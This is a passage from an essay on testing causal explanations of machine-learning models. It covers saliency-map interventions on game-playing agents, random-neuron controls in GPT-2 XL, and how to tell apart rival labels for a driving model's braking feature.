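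In 2017, Palminteri and colleagues surveyed about 300 papers and found that fewer than a fifth of those comparing models had simulated any of those models. *Latent subdimensions of anxiety and depression differentially influence exertion of effort* (2026) did so, simulating four groups of 50 people from its best model and comparing the simulated choices with those of the real participants.

Hahn and Zoubir's model would probably fail such a test. It missed 7 of the 22 test frames in which the driver in the traffic jam slowed down. If a simulated stop lasted two seconds, or 20 frames, and the errors were scattered through it at the same rate, the car would hold its speed or accelerate in about six of those frames, which is not how people brake. The problem is easy to miss in an accuracy score, and it suggests that the model lacks whatever makes a driver keep braking.

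Even a realistic simulation wouldn't show that the features are the driver's reasons. Musslick (2025) points out that a program can usefully stand in for human participants without explaining their behaviour, just as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

### Changing one thing

Researchers have to change something to test a causal claim, and the most useful changes are ones where two labels predict different results. Wilson and Collins stress that the competing explanation should be a serious one. Comparing models shows only which candidate did best, and there are always others nobody considered.

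Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation of how a program plays Breakout, a game in which a bouncing ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The explanation was that the program had learned to aim at tunnels through the wall, because a saliency map highlighted the area around one. But the map would look the same if the program responded to that part of the screen for some other reason. To test this, they moved the whole wall sideways, which kept the tunnel intact but changed its position. The highlighting grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. It also didn't follow the tunnel when they moved the ball and paddle left along with the wall. The highlighting therefore depended heavily on location.

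This undermines the map as evidence that the program aims at tunnels. It doesn't quite rule out that aim, because the experiment measured the highlighting and not where the ball went. Another experiment in the same paper shows that the program's behaviour can change without a matching change in the highlighting. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Altering the displayed score made the program play worse, to differing degrees, but hardly changed the highlighting.

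Sometimes a simple measurement is enough to reject a label. In the game Amidar, saliency maps seemed to highlight enemies when they were near the player, which suggested that the program had learned to watch for nearby enemies. But over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found at best a very weak relation between distance and highlighting. Moving the enemies closer also made almost no difference to the highlighting.

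An intervention can also change too much, which Atrey and colleagues call "fat-hand", a borrowed term. For example, moving the player to a new position also changes its distance from everything else. Blurring part of the screen produces images that the game never could, and a network may respond to their strangeness. Moving the bricks inside the game avoids this. Deleting the car ahead from the driving model's scan would have the same problem as blurring, because it would leave a hole in the road that no real scanner would record.

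A test of a label needs randomly chosen features as a control, because disturbing almost any part of a network can change what it does. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activity of selected neurons with their activity for the year 2000. If those neurons encoded the year, the model should have answered 2001. Neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except when the labels were about numbers. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words had far more effect, so the network did contain the information, but the labels mostly identified the wrong neurons. Ahmed and colleagues' steering results are more convincing partly because they passed the same control.

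However, a feature can beat the random controls and still have the wrong name, so researchers also need cases where rival names disagree.

### Was the driver too close, or still stopping?

Hahn and Zoubir's feature D3 is a good case for these tests. They interpret it as showing a driver who brakes because he is too close to the car ahead, even though that car is speeding up. But he could also be finishing a braking manoeuvre he began earlier, when the car ahead was slower.

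Both explanations need to be more definite before anyone can test them. "Too close" could mean that he brakes whenever he is less than one second behind the car ahead, even if the gap is growing and whatever he was doing before. "Still finishing" could mean that once he starts braking for a slower car, he keeps braking for about a second, however large the gap becomes. The exact figures matter less than choosing them before looking at the data.

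Part of the label can be checked without new recordings, because the speeds and boxes in the KITTI files are enough to work out how fast the car ahead was going. Suppose the driver is doing 8 metres per second while the gap grows by 1 metre per second. Half a second later he is doing 7, and the gap is growing by 2. The car ahead is doing 9 both times, and only seems to speed up because the driver is slowing down. If all the moments when D3 is strong are like this, the "the car ahead speeds up" part of the label is false, even if the driver really was too close.

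The same files show when each braking began. If D3 is strong just as the driver starts to brake, with the gap already growing, he can't be finishing an earlier braking at that moment. If D3 appears only later in a braking, the rival explanation remains possible, but so does "too close", because the gap is usually short by then. The driver stopped only once in this recording, so even a clear result would apply only to that stop.

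It would be unfair to test the explanations by comparing how well two rules predict braking, one based on the gap and the other on whether the driver was braking a moment ago. The second rule would almost certainly predict better whichever explanation was right, because a driver who is braking, or not braking, is usually still doing the same a moment later.

Researchers could test whether D3 can distinguish the explanations by using artificial drivers. They could program one driver to brake whenever the gap is short and another to finish every braking it starts, then run both through simulated traffic jams, turn the results into the same coarse grids, and fit Hahn and Zoubir's model to each. Suppose a picture like D3 turned up in 90 per cent of the fits to the first driver and 80 per cent of the fits to the second. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, finding D3 in a real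 recording would raise the probability of "too close" from 50 per cent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent, so the picture would be almost no help in choosing between the labels.

Changing the scans wouldn't help either. D3 is a picture of particular cells, so if someone moved the car ahead further away in a scan, D3 would weaken and the model would probably stop predicting braking. This would support a causal claim about the model, but not about the driver, who might still have carried on braking. The model can't represent that possibility because its input covers only two frames and it treats every moment separately.

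What would separate the explanations is new recordings of situations in which they disagree.

| Situation | If he brakes because he is too close | If he is finishing an earlier braking |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is short and growing, and he wasn't braking | He starts to brake | He doesn't brake |
| The gap is long and growing, and he was already braking | He releases the brake | He carries on for about a second |

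In the first situation, a car pulls out of a side street just in front of him and accelerates away. He might brake simply because the merging car surprised him, so researchers should compare close merges with distant ones. If he brakes no more often after the close ones, "too close" is refuted. In the second situation, the car he is braking for turns off, and the next car is far ahead and moving faster. If he stops braking as soon as he has had time to react, "still finishing" is refuted. Both explanations could also be partly right, in which case he would brake after close merges and also keep braking after the lane cleared.

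Ordinary traffic contains both situations, but it might take many hours of driving to record enough of them with the same speeds and gaps. In a driving simulator, researchers could arrange for the driver to be travelling at 8 metres per second, 6 metres behind a car travelling at 10. In half the runs he would have reached that speed by braking, and in the other half he would have been driving steadily when the car merged. If he was braking one second later in 18 of 20 runs of the first kind and 3 of 20 of the second, that would count heavily against "too close" as the explanation. If the figures were 18 and 16, they would count against the rival explanation instead.

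It would also help to record how hard the driver presses the brake pedal. The KITTI car measured its own acceleration, and a car can keep slowing while the driver is already easing off the pedal. If the pressure is falling whenever D3 is strong, the driver is probably finishing braking; if it is rising, he is responding to something new.

None of this would show that closeness was his reason. To test that, researchers need to make the distance he believes is there differ from the real one. In the simulator, they could make the car ahead slightly larger so that it looks nearer than it is, and ask him on some runs to estimate the distance. If he brakes because he thinks he is too close, he should brake more for the enlarged car than for a normal-sized one at the same real distance. If he says the enlarged car is nearer but brakes exactly as before, he is not acting on his belief about the distance.
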